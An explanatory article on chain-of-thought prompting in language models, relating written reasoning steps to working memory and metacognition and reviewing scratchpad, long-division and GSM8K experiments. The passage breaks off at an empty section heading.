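# Chain-of-thought prompting in language models: working memory, metacognition and the effect on reasoning

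## What chain-of-thought, working memory and metacognition mean

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Language models are the programs that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a user asks for 47 × 36, the model can answer "1,692" directly, or it can first write out the steps 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, then 1,410 + 282 = 1,692. In the second case, both partial products are already in the text when the model gets to the total, so it only has to add them.

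Language models often do better on multi-step problems when they write out the steps. One explanation is that the text serves as working memory, since the model can read back what it has written. Another is that writing the steps is a form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Psychologists coined or refined both terms to describe people, and gave each a fairly exact meaning. Whether the text works as memory, whether writing it improves reasoning, and whether any of this counts as metacognition are separate questions. A shopping list, for example, works as memory without involving metacognition.

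### How a language model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a number like 1,692 may take up one token or several. Producing one token takes one run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass. The network turns each token of the text so far into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens, by a mechanism called attention, and then transforms every vector separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text.

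A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it applies the same number per token to a hard problem as to an easy one. If it answers 47 × 36 directly, it has to produce the first token of the answer in a single forward pass. If it writes out the steps first, it makes many forward passes before it reaches the total, and each pass takes in all the text that the earlier ones produced.

Attention is what makes the earlier text usable. In each layer, the network computes a "key" and a "value" vector for every token, and a "query" vector for the token it is working on. It multiplies the query q with each key k_j to get a score, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

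w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The output is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j w_j v_j, so a token with a tiny weight contributes almost nothing. When the model is about to write the total of 1,410 and 282, it can put most of its weight on those two numbers, even if a lot of other text separates them from the total.

Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the technical documentation for its Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can draw on, "including the response itself", and calls it a "working memory" for the model. The company's newest models have windows of a million tokens, but accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot. The reasoning steps a model writes also count towards the window. With older Claude models, the company's software removes the steps from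 earlier turns of a conversation once the model has answered, while with most newer ones it keeps them by default.

Besides the text in its window, a model draws on facts that training has stored in its weights, the numbers that define the network and stay the same while it writes. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls this built-in knowledge parametric memory. People also store the answers to small sums. Csíkos (2022), in *Metacognitive and Non-Metacognitive Processes in Arithmetic Performance*, points out that the average adult who hears "5 + 2" retrieves the answer as a fact, with no calculation to describe. A model may well do the same with sums that are common in its training data, in which case writing out an intermediate step adds little.

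### What carries over besides the words

More than the visible text passes from one forward pass to the next. The software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. When the model produces its next token, attention reads from these stored vectors, which can hold more than the word they belong to. At the equals sign in "47 × 6 =", for instance, the vectors in the upper layers may already contain most of the product, although no digit of it is in the text yet. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (Shan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) counts the cache as a form of memory, alongside memory in text and memory in the weights.

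The cache contains only what the computer could work out again from the text and the weights. An engineer can delete it, feed the same tokens back in, and get the same vectors, apart from rounding differences. Information in the cache also moves only upward through the layers, so a given layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens but not what higher layers computed there. The finished result of one pass can therefore return to the bottom of the stack only through the token that the software picked and added to the text.

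This complicates any experiment on written steps, because a researcher who changes the words also changes the cache that the network computes from them. Even a token with no useful meaning gives the network one more position at which every layer computes and stores something. If a model does better with steps than without them, the cause may be the wording, the extra computation, or both.

### Four ways to get written steps

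Chain-of-thought prompting began as a way of wording a prompt so that a model writes out its reasoning in steps. In the few-shot form, the user gives a few worked examples, each with a question, a step-by-step solution and an answer, then adds a new question for the model to answer in the same way. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google made this form widely known in 2022. The zero-shot form replaces the examples with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Neither form changes the model's weights, so the model must already have been able to write the steps.

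Developers train a model to use a scratchpad by showing it many problems with the intermediate results written in a fixed format, such as one line per digit of an addition with the carry marked, until it uses the same format for new problems. The format makes the steps easy to check, but the model learns only one procedure for one type of task.

Reasoning models write long chains of thought without being asked, usually because developers have trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. *Prompt engineering*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes such models as generating "an internal chain of thought" and as generally slower and more expensive than the company's GPT models. The distinction between the two families has since become less clear, and OpenAI now reports how many "reasoning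 tokens" its GPT-5.5 uses.

By 2026 the leading models routinely write out steps. In Claude Fable 5.2, "thinking", Anthropic's name for these steps, is always on. The model sets the amount for each request, and developers can only adjust its depth. In the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, thinking is on by default, but developers can turn it off. A sample in Anthropic's documentation shows the steps for finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The model divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, and then finds that 21 divides 147 exactly, so the answer is 21. Each line uses the remainder from the line before.

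Advice to users has reversed as a result. OpenAI told users of its o-series models, which began with o1, to avoid the phrase "think step by step" because training had already taught the models to do this, according to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. Results from 2022 on the phrase's effects may therefore not apply to a model that writes out the steps without being asked.

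Limited access is also an obstacle to studying the newest models. Users see only a summary of Claude's thinking, which Anthropic states is "never the raw chain of thought". Outside researchers who want to examine the actual reasoning steps need a model whose developer makes them available.

### Working memory in people

In psychology, working memory is the limited capacity to hold information briefly and work with it at the same time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives mental calculation as the classic example, because a person has to keep some numbers in mind while shifting attention to particular digits. People who hear a new series of items once can typically repeat no more than three or four of them.

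The British psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch published the best-known account in 1974. They wanted to know what short-term memory is for. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) recounts the puzzle of an earlier patient whose memory span was severely reduced but who had no obvious general problem with thinking. Baddeley and Hitch imitated his condition in healthy adults by filling their short-term memory with irrelevant material while they reasoned, read prose or learned lists of words. Performance got moderately worse when the load filled the memory span and hardly changed when the load was well below it. It should have collapsed if these tasks depended entirely on short-term memory.

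Baddeley and Hitch concluded that working memory includes more than a passive store. In their model, a "phonological loop" holds speech-like material, which fades quickly unless the person rehearses it silently, and a "central executive" directs attention and carries out operations. They later added a store for visual and spatial material and another for combined impressions. Multiplying 47 by 36 in one's head uses both the loop and the executive. One has to remember 1,410 while working out 6 × 47, and within that step remember the 4 carried over from 6 × 7 = 42. Hitch and colleagues report that experiments in which people calculate while doing a second task show that mental arithmetic depends mainly on the loop and the executive, and that carrying or borrowing increases the load on both.

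By this definition, a context window only loosely matches the storage half of working memory. It holds up to a million tokens, while a person holds a few items. People lose unattended material from working memory within seconds, whereas text in the window stays there word for word, even if the model uses it less reliably as the window fills. In these respects a chain of thought is more like a sheet of paper than the phonological loop. The manipulation half has to take place in the network's layers, so it is fairer to compare human working memory with the text and the network together. Whether that combination behaves like working memory is an empirical question.

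The central executive is the weakest part of the psychological model. Critics have objected that it amounts to a little man in the head who does the thinking the theory was supposed to explain. Baddeley and Hitch later drew on a theory in which a supervisory system intervenes when routine fails and monitors whether the action is succeeding. That brings working memory close to metacognition, although monitoring a task differs from assessing one's own thinking.

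### Metacognition: monitoring and control

The child psychologist John Flavell coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s. He defined it as "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena", as quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. This covers both a student's belief that she is bad at remembering names and her sense, halfway through a proof, that something has gone wrong.

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided thinking into two levels, a framework that most later research on metacognition uses. The object level does the task, such as learning a word or adding numbers. The meta level contains a model of what the object level is doing, but the object level has no model of the meta level. In monitoring, the meta level receives information from the object level and updates its model. In control, information flows the other way, and the meta level starts, continues,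 changes or stops what the object level does.

Metacognition requires both monitoring and control. Nelson and Narens compare a system that monitors but cannot intervene to a mere spy, and control needs monitoring because control alone brings back no information. The loop can work badly and still count as metacognition. In an earlier experiment by Nelson and his colleague Leonesio, students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall everything on the test. They recalled 49%. The students had monitored their learning and acted on the result by stopping, but their monitoring was far too optimistic.

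The multiplication from the beginning shows the difference between memory and metacognition. A pupil works out 6 × 7 = 42, writes down the 2 and notes a small 4 above the next column, using the paper as memory. If she then forgets the zero in the second row, she writes 141 instead of 1,410 and gets 423. She is monitoring her work when she notices that 423 must be too small, because 40 × 30 alone is 1,200, and controlling it when she crosses out the row and does it again. A classmate who recalculates every sum because the teacher insists on it may write exactly the same lines without having noticed anything. Similarly, a model that writes "let me check" in its chain of thought may not have noticed an error.

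A correct answer does not establish metacognition either. Csíkos observes that a small child who works out 5 + 2 by counting on her fingers uses a richer set of strategies than an adult who just knows the answer, though the child is not better at arithmetic. Theorists also disagree about whether metacognition requires words. Toddlers of 20 months turn to an adult for help selectively, when they cannot remember where a toy is, long before they can talk about their own minds. Some theorists take this as metacognition based on feelings of uncertainty. Others reserve the term for explicit judgments about one's own mental states and attribute the toddlers' behavior to simpler learning.

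Nelson and Narens recommend treating people's descriptions of their own thinking as data to be explained. They compare introspection to a telescope. An astronomer may take the image at face value, but someone who studies telescopes wants to know what the instrument shows correctly and what it distorts. The same caution applies to a model's written account of its reasoning.

Researchers on language models have used the word "metacognition" much more freely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, and note that many papers apply the term whenever a model reflects on its output and revises it. Some of the definitions they collect require only that a model assess whether it knows something. A stricter one requires a model to change strategy when the task changes and keeping the old strategy would worsen its performance, and to leave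 observable signs of the change. A chain of thought with a corrected line already counts as metacognition in the loose sense, but to meet Nelson and Narens's standard, a researcher would have to show that the model had registered something about its own processing and that this led to the correction.

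## Long division written out in steps: the context window as a workspace

Before chain-of-thought prompting became widely known in 2022, a few researchers had trained models to write out intermediate steps. In *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, Recchia (2021) did this for long division with the smallest version (125 million parameters) of GPT-Neo, a freely available model. He suggested that the steps gave the model something like a working memory.

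The task was to find the remainder when dividing numbers of up to eight digits. An earlier team had trained a transformer on two million such questions with their answers, and it got just under 40% of new ones right. Recchia fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an already trained model, on only 200 problems, each with a demonstration that recorded every step of the solution, including where to look.

### A division on squared paper

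Each demonstration is a string of text that lists actions on a grid of 99 by 99 squares, each of which can hold one symbol. "Write" puts a symbol at a given coordinate, and "look" gives a coordinate followed by the symbol there. "Clear" empties the scratch area, which is the rightmost two-fifths of the grid. The strings also contain notes in curly braces, such as "{ carry the 1 }", which Recchia calls no-ops because they don't change the grid.

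To divide 1862 by 16, the demonstrator (a script, though a person could do the same by hand) first writes the problem on the grid. It then compares 16 with 18, the first two digits of 1862. It notes that the two 1s are equal, then compares the 6 with the 8 and writes "{ 6 , 8 larger }". So 16 goes into 18 at least once. To find out how many times, the demonstrator keeps adding 16 on the scratch paper until the sum is too large. Here 16 fits and 32 does not, so the first digit of the quotient is 1. Subtracting 16 from 18 leaves 2, and bringing down the 6 gives 26. Subtracting 16 again leaves 10, and bringing down the 2 gives 102. The demonstrator now writes 16, 32, 48, 64, 80, 96 and 112 on the scratch paper. The sixth sum, 96, is the last one that fits. Subtracting it from 102 leaves 6, and the string ends with "{ final remainder is 6 }".

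At test time, the model got only the question and had to generate the whole string itself. It could misread its own work, writing a 5 in a square, then "looking" at the same square and reporting an 8. Recchia therefore had a separate program keep track of the grid. When the model reported a symbol that differed from the one in the square, the program put in the right symbol and the model continued from there. He calls this environment forcing. The program did no arithmetic and never chose the next step. Long solutions outgrew GPT-Neo's context window, but a "look" could also bring back a digit that had dropped out of it.

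Recchia compared four kinds of training text and tested each resulting model on two sets of 500 new questions. The main set came from the same test data the earlier team had used.

| What the model wrote before its answer | Main test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| "Write" actions | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| "Write" and "look" actions | 60.2% | 66.8% |
| "Write" and "look" actions, and notes | 81.8% | 85.4% |

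The model learned almost nothing from 200 examples that showed only the answers. Adding only the "write" actions put the intermediate sums and differences into the text, where attention could reach them, but the model still failed on 99 questions out of 100. This is hard to explain if written steps help simply by storing intermediate results. Accuracy rose only when the text also recorded which digits mattered for the next step.

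Recchia located the first error in each of the best model's 91 wrong answers on the main set. In 44 of them, the model had done the whole division correctly and then miscopied the result into the final note, often by a single digit. In another 13 it miscopied a number from one part of the grid to another, and in 12 it wrote down the wrong problem at the start. Only 22 went wrong in the working itself, mostly in comparing or subtracting numbers. If the model had copied those 44 results correctly, it would have scored 90.6%.

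### The workspace argument and its confound

Based on these results, Recchia cautiously compares the generated text to human working memory, describing it as a "workspace" where the model can store symbols and refer to them later. The text can also reduce a scattered pattern to a single symbol. Whether 18 is larger than 16 depends on four digits in different places, but once the word "larger" is in the text, the next step can depend on that one word. He also treats the grid as a kind of external memory, since "look" brings symbols back into the context window when the model needs them.

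The copying errors fit the idea that the context window is a workspace, though not a very reliable one. Most failures came from moving symbols around, and few came from arithmetic. In most of these cases, the right number was already in the text and the model copied it incorrectly.

But Recchia's experiment can't show that storage caused the improvement, because the models differed in their training data as well as in what they wrote at test time. A model trained on 200 full demonstrations has had far more instruction in long division than one trained on 200 bare answers. Recchia attributes the effect of "look" partly to learning, since the extra actions break a hard pattern into several easy ones that a model can learn from few examples. These actions also gave the model more forward passes per problem and let the outside program correct its misreadings, which it could not do for a model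 that never "looked".

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) point out in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* that written steps both supervise the model during training and act as a scratchpad when it later solves a problem. To separate these two effects, a researcher can train a model with steps and then have it answer without them. If the model keeps its accuracy, the benefit came from the training, but if accuracy collapses, the model probably needed the text.

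### Scratchpads for sums and programs

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to add using a scratchpad, as part of a larger study at Google and MIT. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the sum, 86. The models had between 2 million and 1 billion parameters and learned from 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could do the task, while models trained to answer directly failed at every size. On numbers with nine or ten digits, longer than any in the training data, the direct models failed completely, and the scratchpad models improved with size.

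The second task was to evaluate polynomials. For −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the scratchpad lists the terms −7, 7 and 5 before the total of 5. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters got 31.8% right when it answered directly and 50.7% with the scratchpad. A model with 137 billion parameters, given four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, improved from 8.8% to 20.1%. Its weights were the same in both cases, so extra training on steps can't explain this gain, although the model may have learned the method from the examples.

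In the third task, the models had to predict the output of Python programs. The scratchpad was a trace that listed each line of code as the computer would run it, followed by the current value of every variable. On simple artificial programs, fine-tuned models got 20% right without a trace and 41.5% with one. On programs written by people, the scratchpad at first lowered accuracy. After training on only 374 programming tasks, the model solved 5.1% of test tasks with a trace and 10.3% without. Nye and colleagues then added about 17,000 programs that the model had generated, with their correct traces. Accuracy rose to 17.3% with a trace but fell to 5.1% without one. Further data raised accuracy with a trace to 26.6%. A scratchpad apparently helps only once the model has learned to use it well.

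The model could generate at most 512 tokens, and a program with a long loop needs a long trace. The researchers therefore scored only the 212 of 500 test tasks whose correct traces fit, so the published accuracies describe only programs with shorter traces.

A scratchpad may have another benefit besides the extra computation and the storage in the text. Writing a result down turns it into a definite token, which should keep small errors from building up inside the network.

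To test whether the additional information in training was solely responsible for the improvement, they took the addition models that had learned with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training brought no significant benefit, so they conclude that the additional information was not the only cause.

### Taking the steps away slowly

Deng and colleagues got a very different result by removing the steps gradually. They started with a model that wrote out long multiplication in full, then deleted a few tokens from the start of the working at each stage of training until none were left. GPT-2 Small, which is about the size of Recchia's model, then solved 99% of multiplications of two nine-digit numbers with no written steps. The same model trained only on answers solved 29% with four-digit numbers and 0% with nine-digit numbers.

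The speed of removal may explain the disagreement with Nye and colleagues, who switched to direct answers all at once. The model did worse when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per round of training instead of 8.

On school word problems, their method recovered less of the benefit. Mistral 7B got 38% right when trained on answers only, 51% after the gradual removal and 68% when it wrote out its steps. The smaller Phi-3 got 28%, 31% and 74%. Training on steps thus accounts for 13 of the 30 points Mistral gained and 3 of Phi-3's 46. The rest depended on writing the steps at test time, or at least on something this training could not replace.

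A model that writes no steps still has to keep its partial results somewhere. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked for them in a two-layer model trained by the gradual method. This model multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, compared with less than 1% for ordinary training on answers. At each position shortly before the answer, the first layer combines one digit from each number and stores information about their product in the vector for that position. When the model produces a digit of the answer, the second layer attends to the positions that hold the products it needs. For the hundreds digit, these include hundreds times units, tens times tens and units times hundreds. The model stores and retrieves intermediate results as the workspace argument describes, but in vectors rather than words. Bai and colleagues also got a model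 to learn multiplication without ever showing it written steps, by training it to predict the running sum from its internal vectors.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, provides further evidence for the training explanation. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) compares small models that learned to give the reasoning before the answer with others that learned to give it afterwards. Those that gave it afterwards did better, even though the reasoning came too late to serve as memory for working out the answer. They could also leave it out at test time.

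Models can still use the steps they do write. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write out long multiplication, then changed a number in the middle of its working. In one problem, 8493 × 7, they changed a carried 2 to a 4. The model then wrote 59,471 instead of the correct 59,451. Correct arithmetic with the altered carry also gives 59,471. The weights were the same before and after the change, so a difference in training can't be the cause.

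The model didn't always use the stored value. When it multiplied a number by 1, it often copied the number and ignored the altered carry. Zhu and colleagues also found that removing the words from the training examples, leaving only numbers and symbols, had little effect on accuracy. These results are fairly direct evidence that the text works as storage, at least for long multiplication.

### When full solutions lowered accuracy

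A few months before Recchia's paper, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that writing out a solution before answering made a model less accurate. Their benchmark, MATH, consists of 12,500 high-school competition problems with step-by-step solutions. They trained their models on an equal mix of problems followed by the final answer and problems followed by the full solution, so the same model could do either, depending on the prompt. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 6.9% right when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first.

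This comparison avoids the confound in Recchia's study because both scores come from one set of weights. Training on the solutions seemed to help slightly, since a model trained on answers alone scored 6.3%. That is weak evidence, because the difference is about 30 of the 5,000 test problems, compared with about 80 for the loss from writing solutions.

Hendrycks and colleagues suspected a snowballing effect, in which a mistake in a partial solution leads to more mistakes in the text that follows. They also gave a smaller GPT-2 model parts of the correct solution. Even when it was given everything except the final answer, the model got only about 40% right. Not every answer follows immediately from the text before it, but the result suggests that the model had trouble using good steps as well as writing them.

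Recchia attributes the contrast with his own result to the size and form of the steps. His demonstrations spell out each look and each digit in a fixed notation, while a MATH solution is a few sentences of English and formulas, each of which may leave much of the reasoning unstated. Long division also follows one set procedure, whereas a competition problem requires the solver to find a method, and recording the steps carefully doesn't help if the method is wrong.

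English itself was probably not the obstacle. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on school problems that take two to eight simple steps. It got 20.6% right when it wrote a solution in ordinary sentences first, and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer. The same confound applies to this comparison, and a calculator did the arithmetic in the written solutions, but accuracy was higher with written solutions, the opposite of the result on MATH.

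Later work supports snowballing, at least across a long exchange. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then made a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got the hundredth turn wrong, even when the researchers counted only whether it had added the new number correctly. Larger models were just as susceptible. Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning may train a model to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern in the text, and the software removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns. The models'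 reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided the problem partly by not reading the old entries in the workspace.

The 2021 scores are now out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated from the trend they saw that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH. By 2022, Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and further training on mathematical text, had reached 33.6% with written steps. In 2025, large models that answered directly could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once in the running-total task, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176.

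### A marker for working memory

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, built the memory analogy into the vocabulary of Meta AI's language model for science, also called Galactica. Its training data included about 21,500 problems with step-by-step working between special opening and closing markers. A user could then add the opening marker after a question to make the model write out its steps, with no worked examples in the prompt.

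On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the marker raised the accuracy of the largest, 120-billion-parameter model from 35.8% to 41.3%. The 30-billion-parameter model gained about seven points. The two smallest lost a little, though their scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing. As on MATH, each comparison uses the same weights with and without written steps, but here the larger models benefited. Even the largest model's results varied by subject, rising from 38.1% to 54.2% in elementary mathematics but falling from 33% to 27% in abstract algebra.

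Taylor and colleagues had two objections to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The first is that it depends on finding a prompt that reliably produces good steps, often with examples that take up space in the context window. An underlying problem is that people who write out a solution put down the main steps and do the smaller ones in their heads. Asked for the average of 43, 29, 51 and 13, someone might write that the sum is 136 and the average is 34, without showing the additions. A model trained on such text learns to skip the same steps, although it may be unable to do them in a single forward pass.

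The markers were meant to fix this with training examples that spell out more of the working. On MATH, however, the largest Galactica model scored 16.6% with the markers and 20.4% with a conventional chain-of-thought prompt containing five worked examples. The markers saved the space that those examples take up in the prompt. The researchers describe their special training set as neither very large nor very diverse.

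Their second objection is that chain-of-thought prompting makes a neural network do arithmetic, a task better suited to an ordinary computer program. Galactica could therefore write a short program as part of its working. In one example, the model calculates the force needed to lift a 35-millimetre needle off the surface of water. It rearranges the formula in text, writes a line of Python to multiply 0.0728 by twice 0.035, and uses the program's output, 0.0051 newtons, as its answer. The researchers left this feature off in their experiments, so the network did all the arithmetic behind the published scores.

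## School word problems: the evidence for step-by-step prompts, from 2022 to 2026

Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it avoids the main confound in the scratchpad experiments. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared prompts with and without written steps in several of the largest models of the time.

Their best-known results come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had published a year earlier. One of its 1,319 test problems is about Josh, who buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. To find his profit, you have to work out the new value ($200,000) and the total cost ($130,000), then subtract. Researchers have used GSM8K ever since, so we can trace how the prompt's effect has changed on a single benchmark.

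### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues put eight example problems with answers before each test question. In one of them, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The ordinary prompt then gives only "The answer is 39." The chain-of-thought prompt first explains that they started with 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates and had 74 − 35 = 39 left.

The researchers tested three families of Google models (LaMDA, PaLM and UL2) and two from OpenAI (GPT-3 and Codex, which specializes in computer code). The largest model in each family scored as follows on GSM8K.

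| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The best earlier result was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on GSM8K and combined with a second model that judged its solutions. PaLM slightly exceeded this with eight examples and no fine-tuning.

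The exact wording of the examples mattered somewhat. When two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same eight problems, LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6%. With deliberately terse steps it scored 11.1%, still well above the 6.5% it scored without steps. Wording mattered more on some other tasks. When three team members wrote prompts for reversing a list of five items, two failed to find one that worked, while the third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

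### Small models and one-step problems

Small models did worse when prompted to reason step by step. On GSM8K, LaMDA with 8 billion parameters fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, GPT-3 with 6.7 billion fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, and PaLM with 8 billion fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. These models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and some never arrived at an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a year earlier that GPT-2 also lost accuracy on MATH when it wrote out steps.

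Wei and colleagues conclude that the prompt helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. But in their own tests, PaLM with 62 billion parameters tripled its score, from 9.6% to 29.9%, so the threshold seems lower and less definite. To see what a larger model does better, they read 45 of the 62-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions. In 20 it had misunderstood the problem, and in 18 it had left out a step. One problem was to work out how many 6-inch pieces Tracy can cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24, while the largest converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8.

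Step-by-step prompts helped little or not at all on problems that need only one step. A typical one asks how many bottle caps are in a box that held 7 before Linda added 7 more. On a set of 562 such problems, PaLM got 94.1% right with or without the prompts, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8%. Both had little room to improve, but LaMDA had more and rose only from 73.2% to 76.2%. On a companion set of problems with several steps, LaMDA rose from 7.6% to 44.9% and GPT-3 from 33.8% to 91.7%. We would expect this difference if the text a model writes holds intermediate results, because a one-step problem has none.

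### Equations, dots and late reasoning

Written steps could help by turning the problem into arithmetic, giving the network more tokens to compute with, or bringing up relevant knowledge from training. Wei and colleagues tested these possibilities with ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see whether the rest still works. They rewrote the eight examples so that the model would write an equation or a row of dots in place of the usual steps, or write the steps after the answer. The results below are for the largest LaMDA model. ASDiv and MAWPS are collections of mostly easier word problems.

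| What the model wrote | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 38.6% | 43.6% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 46.6% | 57.9% |

Writing only the equation was nearly enough on ASDiv, but it didn't help at all on GSM8K, so the benefit there didn't come only from writing down the equation. Wei and colleagues think that GSM8K problems are too hard to translate into an equation in one go. In one of them, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote the equation 4 + 20 × 0.25, which mixes up minutes and points, and gave the answer as 6. The equation actually equals 9, which happens to be the right total. When LaMDA wrote full sentences, it first found that Mike scored 5 points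 in the second period and then added the 4. Zhu and colleagues could remove the words from written multiplication with little loss in performance, but multiplication problems already consist of numbers, while solving a word problem includes deciding which numbers to combine.

The dots test whether extra computation is enough by itself, since they record nothing about the problem. LaMDA did no better with dots than when it answered directly, so the extra computation wasn't enough here. But the test was limited, because the model wrote only one dot for each character of the equation. That is fewer than twenty dots for Leah's chocolates, while the full solution has about thirty words and symbols. LaMDA also hadn't been trained to use dots, and later studies have examined training models to use such filler tokens.

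When the steps come after the answer, the prompt contains the same worked solutions, but the model has to give its answer before it writes its own steps. If the examples helped mainly by activating relevant knowledge, they should have helped in this order too, but they did not. The effect is even clearer on a task in which the model joins the last letters of two names, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". LaMDA got 77.5% right when it wrote the steps first and 0% when it wrote them afterwards.

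In the distillation study, small models learned more from reasoning that followed the answer, but there the reasoning served as training material. LaMDA's weights stayed the same, so its steps could help only if they were in the text before the answer. The ablations therefore support the idea that the model uses what it has written, but they don't separate the effect of storing intermediate results from that of the longer sequence of computation those results make possible.

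Diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a text in almost any order, provide a more recent test of the same point. Such a model may fill in its answer before it has finished the reasoning. In *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), one such model got 76.9% of 1,069 GSM8K problems right when it could choose the order, and 82.5% when the researchers limited it to a small number of positions at each step. The restriction corrected 59.5% of the errors in which the answer had come first, but only 16.4% of the others.

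### A hundred solutions checked by hand

Wei and colleagues also read 100 of LaMDA's solutions to GSM8K problems, 50 with correct answers and 50 with wrong ones. Nearly all the correct answers followed from correct reasoning, with two exceptions according to the paper's main text and one according to its appendix. In the appendix's example, 36 penguins are sunbathing in the snow. A third of them go for a swim, another third go into a cave to eat, and the question is how many are left. LaMDA calculated that 12 swam and 12 ate, then gave the correct answer, 12, without subtracting anything.

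Models rarely reach the right answer on GSM8K through wrong reasoning, partly because each answer is a number. Wei and colleagues warn that this can happen much more easily on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions.

A correct solution followed by a correct answer doesn't prove that the solution produced the answer, since a model could have computed the answer first and then written a justification for it. That is unlikely for many of these problems, because LaMDA solved 6.5% of GSM8K without steps and 14.3% with them. More than half of the problems it solved with steps were probably ones it could not have solved without writing something first.

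The 50 wrong solutions divide almost evenly into near misses and serious failures:

- In 4, the only mistake was in the arithmetic. Asked for the number of thorns on 3 bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, LaMDA wrote the right product, 3 × 25 × 8, and gave the result as 300 instead of 600.
- In 8, the reasoning was right but a wrong number had got into it, such as an hourly wage where the number of weeks belonged.
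- In 11, one step was missing. Kelian has one recipe with 20 instructions and another with twice as many. LaMDA found that the second has 40, and stopped there instead of adding the two.
- The other 27 would have needed extensive rewriting, almost always because LaMDA had misunderstood the problem. Eight of these were also incoherent.

Recchia's long-division model failed differently, mostly by miscopying symbols. Only the second group here resembles that failure. More reliable storage would not have helped LaMDA with the 27 problems it misunderstood. Better arithmetic would not have helped much either. When Wei and colleagues had a Python program recalculate the equations in the written steps, LaMDA's score rose from 14.3% to 17.8% and PaLM's from 56.9% to 58.6%.

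"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022) leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". Its hand check assessed the quality of the model's written steps, and a reader can't tell from those steps alone what happened inside the network.

### "Let's think step by step"

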